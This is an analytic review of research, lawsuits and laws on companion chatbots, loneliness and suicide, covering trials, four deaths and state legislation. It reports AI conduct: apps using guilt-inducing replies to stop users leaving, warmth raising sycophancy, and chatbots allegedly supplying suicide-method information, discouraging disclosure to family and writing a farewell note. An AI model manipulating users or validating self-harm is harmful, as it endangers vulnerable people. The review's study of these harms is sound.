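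People who used the app mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower (0.48, interval 0.25 to 0.70) on a well-being questionnaire with an average score a little under 5. The gap was wider among those who disclosed more. This second result was significant when companionship users were defined as the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose (p = 0.002), but not when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions (p = 0.185).

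Users with few close friends and relatives disclosed more to chatbots and were slightly more likely to use them mainly for companionship. However, companionship use was associated with lower well-being to about the same degree whether users had many close ties or few. The study provides no evidence that a chatbot makes up for a lack of friends, or that it harms isolated people more than it harms other users.

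Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. In the study's regression, however, intense use of any kind went with higher well-being, and the link was stronger for people whose networks were one standard deviation below average (a coefficient of about 0.36) than for those one above (0.14). This result does not support the headline, but it does not prove that intense use helps either, since the intensity scale includes questions about emotional connection to chatbots, and people who answer cheerfully may score high on both scales.

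A survey taken at one moment can't show whether companionship with a chatbot makes people unhappy, or whether unhappy people seek it out and have more painful things to disclose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

The same team tried to separate cause from effect by surveying users again a year later. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that intense chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being at the end (p = 0.509), after allowing for earlier well-being and current use. People who were still using chatbots intensively had slightly lower well-being and spent less time with other people. The researchers interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human company. But they measured current use, time with people and final well-being in the same survey, so the study can't show which came first.

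The estimated effect of chatbot use on well-being through lost human company is also tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations for each standard deviation of use. Only 439 of 1,182 participants returned for the follow-up, mostly because the others had left the recruitment website. Heavy users were less likely to return and unhappy people were more likely to, and statistical methods can only partly adjust for these differences.

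More frequent surveys can show more about timing. Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a survey by the psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who questioned 2,000 adults in four countries four times in a year. They linked chatbot use to greater loneliness, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could increase both.

### Trials that gave people a chatbot

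Randomised trials avoid this problem, and most have found little or no effect on loneliness. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each was assigned to text another new student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* puts the drop at around 9%. The chatbot did no better than the journal, even though the researchers had based its design on the psychology of relationships.

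*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) objects that the paired students had briefly met in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both are fair objections to treating the trial as a pure comparison of human and machine. But the chance of meeting again is part of what another person offers, and a lonely student choosing between texting a person and a chatbot would be right to consider it.

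In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, chatbot users reported more desire to connect with others than the word-game players did. This is weak evidence against the fear that chatbots make people want human company less, though people who want more company may still not find it.

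### Warmer chatbots and attachment

The largest trials tested whether a chatbot that behaves like a friend affects people differently from one that behaves like a tool. The main trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the chatbot's manner by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at one of five strengths. At the warm end it joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of its own, while at the cold end it was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned both the strength and the topic, which was either personal matters or British politics.

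| Outcome | Warmer chatbots compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it (0 to 100) | 7.4 higher (5.4 to 9.5) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended (0 to 100) | 6.0 higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | 5.8 higher (3.2 to 8.5) |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health, including loneliness (standard deviations) | 0.04 higher (−0.02 to 0.10) |

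Warmth made people more attached to the chatbot but did not make them healthier, and the narrow intervals rule out all but a very small average benefit. Warm chatbots were 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only four points more in the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more came to like it less while missing it more. Among people who also discussed personal matters, this happened to about one more in every 11.

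People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations), but the personal conversations may not have done harm. Compared with people in a separate trial who had talked to a chatbot only once, those who discussed politics had improved and those who discussed personal matters had stayed the same. That comparison was not randomised. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations were more a missed opportunity than a cause of harm.

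The participants represented the general population, so an average effect of zero could hide a benefit or harm to the few who were isolated. In a laboratory check, the researchers made the model warmer, and its score on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. These settings were somewhat more extreme than those in the trial. If warmth and agreement increase together, a developer who makes a companion warmer may also make it more likely to agree with a suicidal user's reasons for dying.

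### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

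People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the trial, even after adjustment for their loneliness at the start. They also saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. This is the trial's best-known result, but the researchers randomised only the kind of chatbot and the topic. Participants decided how long to talk, and anyone whose month was going badly might have talked for longer. The same doubt applies to the people who phoned the Bristol and Toulouse services.

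Zhao and colleagues' trial is a rough test of whether heavy use causes loneliness. If it does, heavy users should benefit most from stopping, but they benefited no more than lighter users (p = 0.965). People who had used ChatGPT for longer overall did benefit more. Most of these people used it for work and similar tasks, so the comparison can't show whether heavy use of companion chatbots causes loneliness.

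Voice users in the OpenAI and MIT trial were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. But the type of chatbot affected how long people talked, from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice, so users matched on time may differ in other ways, and the comparison loses some of the benefit of randomisation. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but without a group that used no chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT contributed to the fall.

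### Evidence that chatbots help

A conversation with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely soon afterwards. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises experiments in which a companion chatbot eased loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion had better well-being than those without one. These results are compatible with the disappointing trials, because relief after a conversation does not necessarily reduce loneliness over several weeks, just as relief at the end of a crisis-line call often does not last.

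The evidence on older people is promising but limited. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised trials with 190 participants. The estimate favoured the technology by 0.67 standard deviations, but the interval, from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, is too wide to show whether the technology helps or harms. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people who lived alone. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved in the half who were given an AI care robot, relative to the other half. This is one of the few studies to focus on people who live alone, but it was small and needs repeating, and a physical robot differs from an app.

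The most dramatic claim of benefit comes from a survey that Bethanie Maples and other researchers at Stanford published in 2024. Among 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app, 30 said without being asked that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. They may well be right, but the survey had no comparison group, and as with crisis-line callers' accounts, nobody can tell how many would otherwise have died. The survey also could not reach anyone who had died, and people who had found the app useless or harmful were less likely to still be using it. The students used a version of Replika far less capable than current chatbots.

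Medical records have the opposite bias, because patients whose chatbot helps them have little reason to mention it to a psychiatrist. Gioino (2026), in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal*, describes a Danish search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Researchers found notes that linked chatbots to worsening delusions, suicidal ideation and self-harm, and 32 cases in which a chatbot had eased loneliness. Case notes with no comparison group can't establish an increase in suicidal ideation, although Gioino writes that the study found one. They can show that some patients come to harm that their doctors connect with a chatbot, which is enough reason for psychiatrists to ask patients about chatbot use.

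### Therapy chatbots and people at risk

The evidence for therapy chatbots is stronger than the evidence for companion chatbots. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, finds more randomised trials of therapy chatbots, with promising but varied short-term reductions in symptoms. Research on companion chatbots relies more on interviews and observational studies.

A 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, shows why these results don't carry over to suicidal users of companion apps. Over four weeks, depression symptoms fell more among people who could use the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. But the researchers excluded people who were actively suicidal, and staff monitored conversations and stepped in over safety concerns. Companion apps typically screen nobody out and have no clinicians monitoring conversations.

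### Messages that hold users back

Motto's letters placed no demands on patients, but some companion apps pressure users who try to leave. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and other researchers at Harvard Business School examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 goodbyes. More than a third of the replies used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. One app, designed for wellness, sent no such replies.

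In experiments with American adults, such replies increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people who get a plain farewell do very little afterwards. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so a company that treats longer conversations as a sign of satisfaction would misread them.

Nobody seems to have tested these messages on isolated or suicidal users, who could feel the pressure more strongly. Someone who already believes they are a burden may take a guilt-inducing reply as further proof that they let others down. Parting also means more to people who have used a chatbot for a while. When Kirk and colleagues offered participants a final goodbye, people were about twice as likely to accept after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. The two groups came from separate trials,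 however.

### Knowing that a machine wrote the message

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported in 2024 that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. In a larger set of experiments that Matan Rubin and colleagues published in 2025, people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

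Chatbots can probably supply the right words, but they lack the evidence of a person's persistence that moved Motto's patient. The automated texts in Sydney may have helped without such evidence, however.

Most experiments on labels involve brief exchanges, and a label's effect may weaken as people get used to a chatbot. All of Kirk and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to AI, but those with warm chatbots still placed them 14 points closer to "friend" on a 100-point scale from tool to friend, and rated AI assistants 11 points higher on seeming conscious. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is honest and worth doing, but it may do little to limit attachment in someone who has known this for months.

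### Suicide attempts

No trial appears to have measured suicide attempts among companion chatbot users. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and dependence, and Kirk and colleagues used short questionnaires on mood, anxiety and social ties, with no questions about suicide. The evidence that chatbots prevent attempts is personal testimony, and the evidence that they cause them is case reports and individual deaths, which the next section examines.

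A trial that counted suicide attempts would need many participants, but not an impossible number. Among the veterans who got letters after contacting a crisis line, about 7.6% attempted suicide within a year. If a chatbot lowered that share by a quarter, a trial would need about 2,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Kirk and colleagues enrolled 3,534 people across their two main trials. Admitting people at risk of suicide and keeping them safe during the trial would be harder than recruiting enough participants.

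## Deaths after chatbot conversations, and the laws that followed

The evidence that chatbots contribute to suicides comes largely from individual deaths. Four are documented in enough detail to examine: those of Sewell Setzer, Juliana Peralta, Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg. The first three were teenagers whose families sued, so most of what the public knows about their conversations comes from allegations based on messages the families' lawyers selected. Rottenberg's parents did not sue but shared her chat log with journalists.

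| | Sewell Setzer | Juliana Peralta | Adam Raine | Sophie Rottenberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and year of death | 14, 2024 | 13, 2023 | 16, 2025 | 29, 2025 |
| Chatbot | Character.AI | Character.AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
| Length of contact | About ten months | Less than a year | About seven months | Several months |
| Response to signs of danger | A character discussed his suicidal thoughts (alleged) | A character kept talking after she disclosed suicidal thoughts (alleged) | Software flagged 377 messages for self-harm (alleged) | ChatGPT acknowledged her suicidal thoughts |
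| Referral to help | None (alleged) | None (alleged) | More than 100 times, according to OpenAI | Professional help and 988 |
| People the company alerted | None (alleged) | None (alleged) | None (alleged) | None known |

### Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Setzer, who lived in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died in February 2024. The New York Times reported that his parents had noticed him withdrawing and had taken him to a therapist. They did not know that he was telling a fictional character about his suicidal thoughts. The character's replies sometimes discouraged suicide, but only as part of the story, so he had no sign that anyone believed he was in real danger. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024.

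Peralta, who lived in Colorado, started using chatbots at 13 and died within a year, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026). Her family alleges that she told a character about her suicidal thoughts, and that the app neither referred her to a crisis service nor alerted anyone. Her case is the least documented of the four, because the public knows her conversations mainly through her family's complaint.

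### Adam Raine

In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their lawyers at Edelson PC, Raine's parents say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about his distress by late autumn. By their account, his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, when he died. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family find out.

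OpenAI's software apparently detected danger throughout the conversations. According to the family's figures, reported by PPC Land, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. By the software's own estimate, then, more than half of the flags were more likely wrong than right. The family alleges that no flag led anyone to end a conversation or bring in a human, which would be harder to excuse for the 23 flagged with more than 90% confidence.

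OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also said he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. It added that he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

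The two accounts are compatible. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have checked whether any recommendation worked. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) also reports the family's count, in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Raine did. This count is less damning than it sounds, because ChatGPT's messages are usually longer than its users' and every referral to a suicide hotline adds to the total.

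The family also alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to let users feel heard and never to change the subject or quit the conversation. In February 2025, the company allegedly removed suicide from its list of prohibited topics. The family links this change to the steep rise in Raine's use. But a teenager whose crisis was deepening might have written more anyway, just as the people who phoned the Bristol doctors were probably those in most danger.

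A flat refusal isn't clearly safer either. Crisis counsellors also stay in the conversation and let people feel heard. They may ask whether someone has a method in mind, to judge the danger and help keep the person safe, but they don't give instructions, and they can send help. Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the family wants ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when methods come up. Withholding information about methods is easy to justify, but ending the conversation as well might feel to a suicidal person like a helpline hanging up.

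OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company filed the transcripts under seal, but the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to check both accounts.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg's log runs to nearly 1,800 pages. NPR reports that she used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications, and gave it a popular prompt that made it act as a therapist called Harry. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and produced a six-step plan that included professional help, a safety plan and the 988 number. It refused twice to write a farewell note, then wrote one the third time she asked.

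She lived with her parents, one of them a psychologist who studies depression, and had a therapist and a close friend. None of them knew that she was suicidal. Her parents learned about the log months later, when the friend asked to see her laptop.

NPR showed the log to Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who founded a non-profit for suicidal people. Whiteside thought ChatGPT had answered Rottenberg's requests without responding to her state of mind. A therapist would have asked what her suicidal thoughts had been like that day, what set them off, and why she did not want to tell her own therapist. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, says ChatGPT presented itself as a therapist but never assessed the risk.

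Reiley also believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided in someone and might still be alive. That is possible, particularly since some people use chatbots to avoid burdening others. But Reiley describes her daughter as successful and deeply ashamed of struggling, and that shame might have kept her silent even without a chatbot.

### Why single cases cannot show cause

About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, and about one adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support. If those users died by suicide at the average rate, nearly 5,000 of them would die each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would leave behind distressing conversations with a chatbot. The true number could be lower, because these users are younger than average, or higher, because people seek support when they are struggling. Either way, a few dozen lawsuits can't show that chatbots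 have increased the number of suicides.

The reported cases also cannot show that the effect is small. Families find a log only if they can open the device and think to look, and few who find one will sue or speak to a journalist. Conversations that kept someone alive are even less likely to become public. JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, concluded in August 2026 that there was little evidence of a causal link across the population, but that the extreme harms to some users justified legislation.

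A chat log also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, which limits the company as much as the families. OpenAI told the court that a full reading of Raine's chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, but no chat history could show that. Suicide has many contributing causes, and the years of suicidal thoughts that OpenAI cites don't rule out ChatGPT as one of them.

A chat log can show how a system behaved. It is a failure if the system gave someone information about suicide methods, or continued the conversation while its own software flagged one message after another, whether or not this changed the outcome. Courts decide whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in one particular death, which is a narrower question than researchers ask. A jury may answer it from a log and the testimony of people who knew the person.

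### The lawsuits in late 2026

No court has decided what caused any of these four deaths. Garcia's case went furthest. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy, so the judge made no finding about what happened. In January 2026, court filings showed that Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, had agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, including Colorado, so no jury will weigh the evidence in her case.

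The Raine case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. In July, the proceeding included about two dozen lawsuits and could grow to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). By December it included 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Progress has been mostly procedural. For example, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

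The families' claims will be easier to prove if the court treats ChatGPT as a product rather than a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, whereas plaintiffs suing over a service generally have to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically seen software that way, so the families can't count on winning this point. Even if they do, they will still have to show that a defect in ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

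Some cases are outside the coordinated group and concern adults. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother and then died by suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause his estate's lawsuit while a state case about his mother's death went ahead.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia). Florida had sued in June. The states' main charge is deception, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when the chatbot promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent.

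A state can generally win a deception case by showing that a company misled consumers, without proving that the product led to a particular death. Such a case can also protect adults, who saw the same safety claims.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. It also reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. In reply to the states, OpenAI said that its protections for young users were "industry-leading", that no system could be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards.

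### What the companies changed

Character.AI added a notice with a crisis line number in October 2024, around the time Garcia sued. In late October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, with a daily time limit until then. The ban protects minors the company identifies from any harm the characters do, but it gave them less than a month to give up chats that some may have depended on. There seem to be no published figures on how they fared. Isolated adults can still use the app as before.

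OpenAI's changes are more varied:

| Change | When | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, with safety notifications to parents | September 2025 | Teenagers whose parents link an account |
| Routing of some sensitive conversations to safer models | By October 2025 | All users |
| Reminders to take a break in long sessions | By October 2025 | All users |
| Trusted Contact | May 2026 | Adults who name someone |
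| ChatGPT for Teens, a set of stricter protections | August 2026 | Teenagers |

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. That weakness is serious for people who talk to a chatbot every night, and Rottenberg's third request may be an example of it. OpenAI says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it has developed tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

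In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a newer model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, the model Raine had used, in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. It also reported reliability above 95% in long conversations. Both figures are encouraging, but they come from conversations that OpenAI chose for being difficult. The results OpenAI has published on its safeguards don't cover what happened to users afterwards, including whether fewer of them harmed themselves.

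Trusted Contact comes closest to a handover. According to NPR's description, an adult user names a contact, who has to agree. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a request to check in, but no transcript. The process brings in a human reviewer and the contact, which none of the four people in these cases appears to have had. OpenAI has not described any step for confirming that the contact saw the message or reached the user.

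The feature's biggest limitation is that users need someone to name, and many of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed said they had no one they trusted to talk to. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that users can also avoid the feature by opening another account, and that a contact who declines could add to the user's distress. She would rather have a trained person join the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures.

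### California's SB 243, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the best known of the new laws, took effect in January 2026. It covers any AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Exemptions include bots used only for customer service or productivity, video game characters that can't discuss mental health or self-harm, and simple voice assistants. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because people don't use it only for productivity, though OpenAI could dispute that.

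| Clause | What the company must do | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | Maintain and publish a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service | All users |
| Disclosure | State that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | All users |
| Disclosure to minors | State that the chatbot is AI in every case | Users the company knows are minors |
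| Break reminders | At least every three hours, suggest a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human | Users the company knows are minors |
| Sexual content | Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions | Users the company knows are minors |
| Suitability warning | State that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Shown to all users |
| Annual report | From July 2027, tell the state how many crisis referrals the chatbot gave and what protocols the company uses | The company as a whole |
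| Private lawsuits | Pay actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Anyone injured by a violation |

The crisis protocol requirement is the most important clause for isolated adults, because a company must have a protocol to offer a companion chatbot. An early version of the bill, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, required a protocol for "addressing" suicidal thoughts that a user expressed. The final version requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, so the main duty moved from responding to the user to controlling what the chatbot writes. The only response the law specifies is a referral, which may do little by itself, judging by the evidence from search engines and crisis lines.

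The disclosure clause adds little for someone who has known for months that the chatbot isn't human. Minors get the notice even if they already know this, but only if the company knows their age, and the law doesn't require the company to find out.

The break reminders will also reach few people because, according to OpenAI's figures, teenagers seldom use ChatGPT for three hours straight. Those who do may be the ones who most need a break, but no trial seems to have tested whether a reminder makes them take one.

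Legislators weakened the reporting requirements more than any other part of the bill. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have made companies report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and undergo regular independent audits. Under the final law, companies count only the referrals. If a company reports 10,000 referrals, the state can't tell whether the company detected 10,000 people in danger or 50,000. A rising count could mean better detection, more distress or more users.

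Private lawsuits mean that enforcement of the law doesn't depend entirely on the state. But a family must show that an injury resulted from a violation of this law, such as a missing referral. That could be harder than showing that the chatbot as a whole contributed to a death. The law leaves other legal claims intact, so families can still sue for negligence or a defective product.

### New York and the other states

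New York's law has been in force since November 2025 and, unlike California's, gives adults the same protection as children. A companion chatbot there must detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. It must also tell users that it isn't human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after. The state attorney general enforces the law, and a family can't sue under it directly.

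*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), by three lawyers at DLA Piper, compares the state laws. Only those of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September 2026. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027. JCOTS counted 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July, probably because it included laws on other kinds of chatbot, such as those offering therapy.

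| Duty | States where it covers adults | States where it covers only minors |
|---|---|---|
| Detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user | All 12 | |
| Escalate when signs are repeated or severe | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon | |
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI | All 12, in different forms | |
| Prevent the chatbot from claiming to be human | Washington | Several others |
| Limit manipulative engagement and emotional dependence | | Most states except New York and Rhode Island |
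| Provide parental controls | | Most states except New York and Rhode Island |

An isolated adult therefore gets a crisis protocol and some form of disclosure almost everywhere these laws apply, but little protection from a chatbot that encourages dependence. For example, several states would restrict the guilt-inducing replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found, but only when the user is a minor.

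Oregon's escalation rule comes closest to addressing the problem in the case records. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting crisis resources, the company must have a further intervention ready, based on clinical best practice. Raine and Rottenberg both kept writing to ChatGPT after it had referred them to such resources. Tobey and colleagues say only Hawaii's law also refers, even indirectly, to clinical practice, because it requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. But SB 243 contains the same requirement.

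Connecticut has the strictest rule for minors. Most states require companies to take reasonable measures against certain outputs, but Connecticut bans them from offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of specified harmful interactions. Since almost any general chatbot is capable of a harmful conversation, companies may find it easier to exclude minors than to meet this standard.

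### Federal and foreign rules

Federal policy helps explain why so many of the duties protect only children. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing onerous AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS found that several states focused on minors for this reason. Its August 2026 report covers proposals in Congress but no federal companion chatbot law in force.

The European Union's AI Act covers adults more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban might cover a companion app that exploited a disabled user's dependence, though the Act does not list loneliness as a vulnerability. Australia's rules, which took effect in March 2026, require companion chatbots to keep children out of conversations about sex,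 self-harm and suicide. Draft rules that China published in December 2025 went furthest on human intervention. When a user threatened suicide, they would have required a person to take over the conversation and the company to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

### The industry's part in the drafting

Technology companies have tried to shape these laws as well as oppose them. McQue reports that they have sought safety rules that exempt some of their key products, and that Google has been drafting chatbot laws around the United States. Companies know their products better than legislators do, and some exemptions are reasonable, since a bot that tracks parcels needs no suicide protocol. But exempting products based on how companies market them would miss much of the risk, because people also confide in general assistants.

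An earlier version of California's SB 243 banned reward systems that encourage addictive use. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, supported it. An industry coalition led by TechNet, a trade association, opposed it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. According to a later legislative analysis, amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games, and the bill lost some supporters as a result. The amendments removed costs that companies would have borne, though the analyses do not establish that the industry wrote them.

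### Objections on speech and privacy

The main constitutional objection to these laws is that they restrict speech. Character.AI argued in Garcia's case that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots write and users' right to read it. The judge was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage, which leaves the question open for other courts. The objection is stronger against laws that dictate what a chatbot may discuss. A rule that made chatbots avoid the subject of suicide entirely would also affect novelists, bereaved people and anyone trying to help a suicidal friend. JCOTS recommends that legislators target design features rather than content. For example, limiting messages that make users feel guilty for ending a conversation leaves them free to discuss any subject.

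Privacy is harder to reconcile with safety. Most of the laws protect minors only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is one. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make reasonable efforts to estimate age, which means collecting more information about adults too. Georgia limits this duty to cases where the risk of sexual content justifies it. The attorneys general face the same tension in their lawsuits, where they accuse OpenAI both of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children, as Bernard and Hendrix describe.

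Detecting suicidal thoughts also requires software to examine private conversations, and a handover requires a person to learn what the software found. SB 243 keeps personal information out of companies' reports to the state but does not restrict what the companies themselves examine. Many people confide in chatbots because nobody else will know. If they expect a disclosure to reach a relative or the police, some will stop confiding, as some people already avoid 988. OpenAI warns users first and sends no transcript, which is a reasonable compromise, but the company has not published figures showing whether users say less as a result.

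## What the cases share, and the design obligations that follow

Everyone who set up one of these services had to decide who would start contact, how often, what it would ask of the person, and what would happen if the person was in danger. These are the main cases, with a typical companion chatbot in the last row:

| Contact | Who starts it | How often | What it asks | Who sends it | Checks and referral | How it ends | Result |
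|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motto's letters | Staff | 24 in five years | Nothing | Someone the patient had met | Only if the patient wrote back | On schedule | Perhaps fewer suicides for two years |
| Newcastle postcards | Hospital | 8 in a year | Nothing | Hospital | None | On schedule | Fewer readmissions, but nearly as many people readmitted |
| Tehran postcards | Hospital | 9 in a year | Nothing | Hospital | None | On schedule | Fewer people attempted suicide |
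| Sydney texts | Hospital | 9 in a year | Nothing | Software, as patients knew | Lists crisis numbers | On schedule | As in Newcastle, but less certain |
| Bristol card | Patient | When needed | To phone in a crisis | On-call doctor | Only if the patient called | After six months | No clear effect |
| Veneto calls | Staff | Twice a week | A short chat | Trained staff | Yes | No fixed end | Fewer suicides than expected; not randomised |
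| WHO contacts | Staff | 9 in 18 months | A short chat | Clinician | Yes | On schedule | Far fewer suicides; high risk of bias |
| Crisis lines | Caller | Usually once | To call and explain | Trained stranger | Yes | When the call or follow-up ends | Callers feel better; effect on deaths unclear |
| Companion chatbot | User | Up to many times a day | To keep talking and, in some apps, not to leave | Software | Often a crisis number, seldom a check | When the user stops or the company withdraws it | No trial has measured attempts |

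No feature in the table cleanly separates contact that helped from contact that did nothing. Deaths seemed to fall most in Veneto and the WHO trial, where staff regularly asked people how they were and could arrange help, but both results are open to serious doubt. Messages that required nothing of people did little visible harm and may have done some good. In Bristol, where patients had to initiate contact, five out of six never did.

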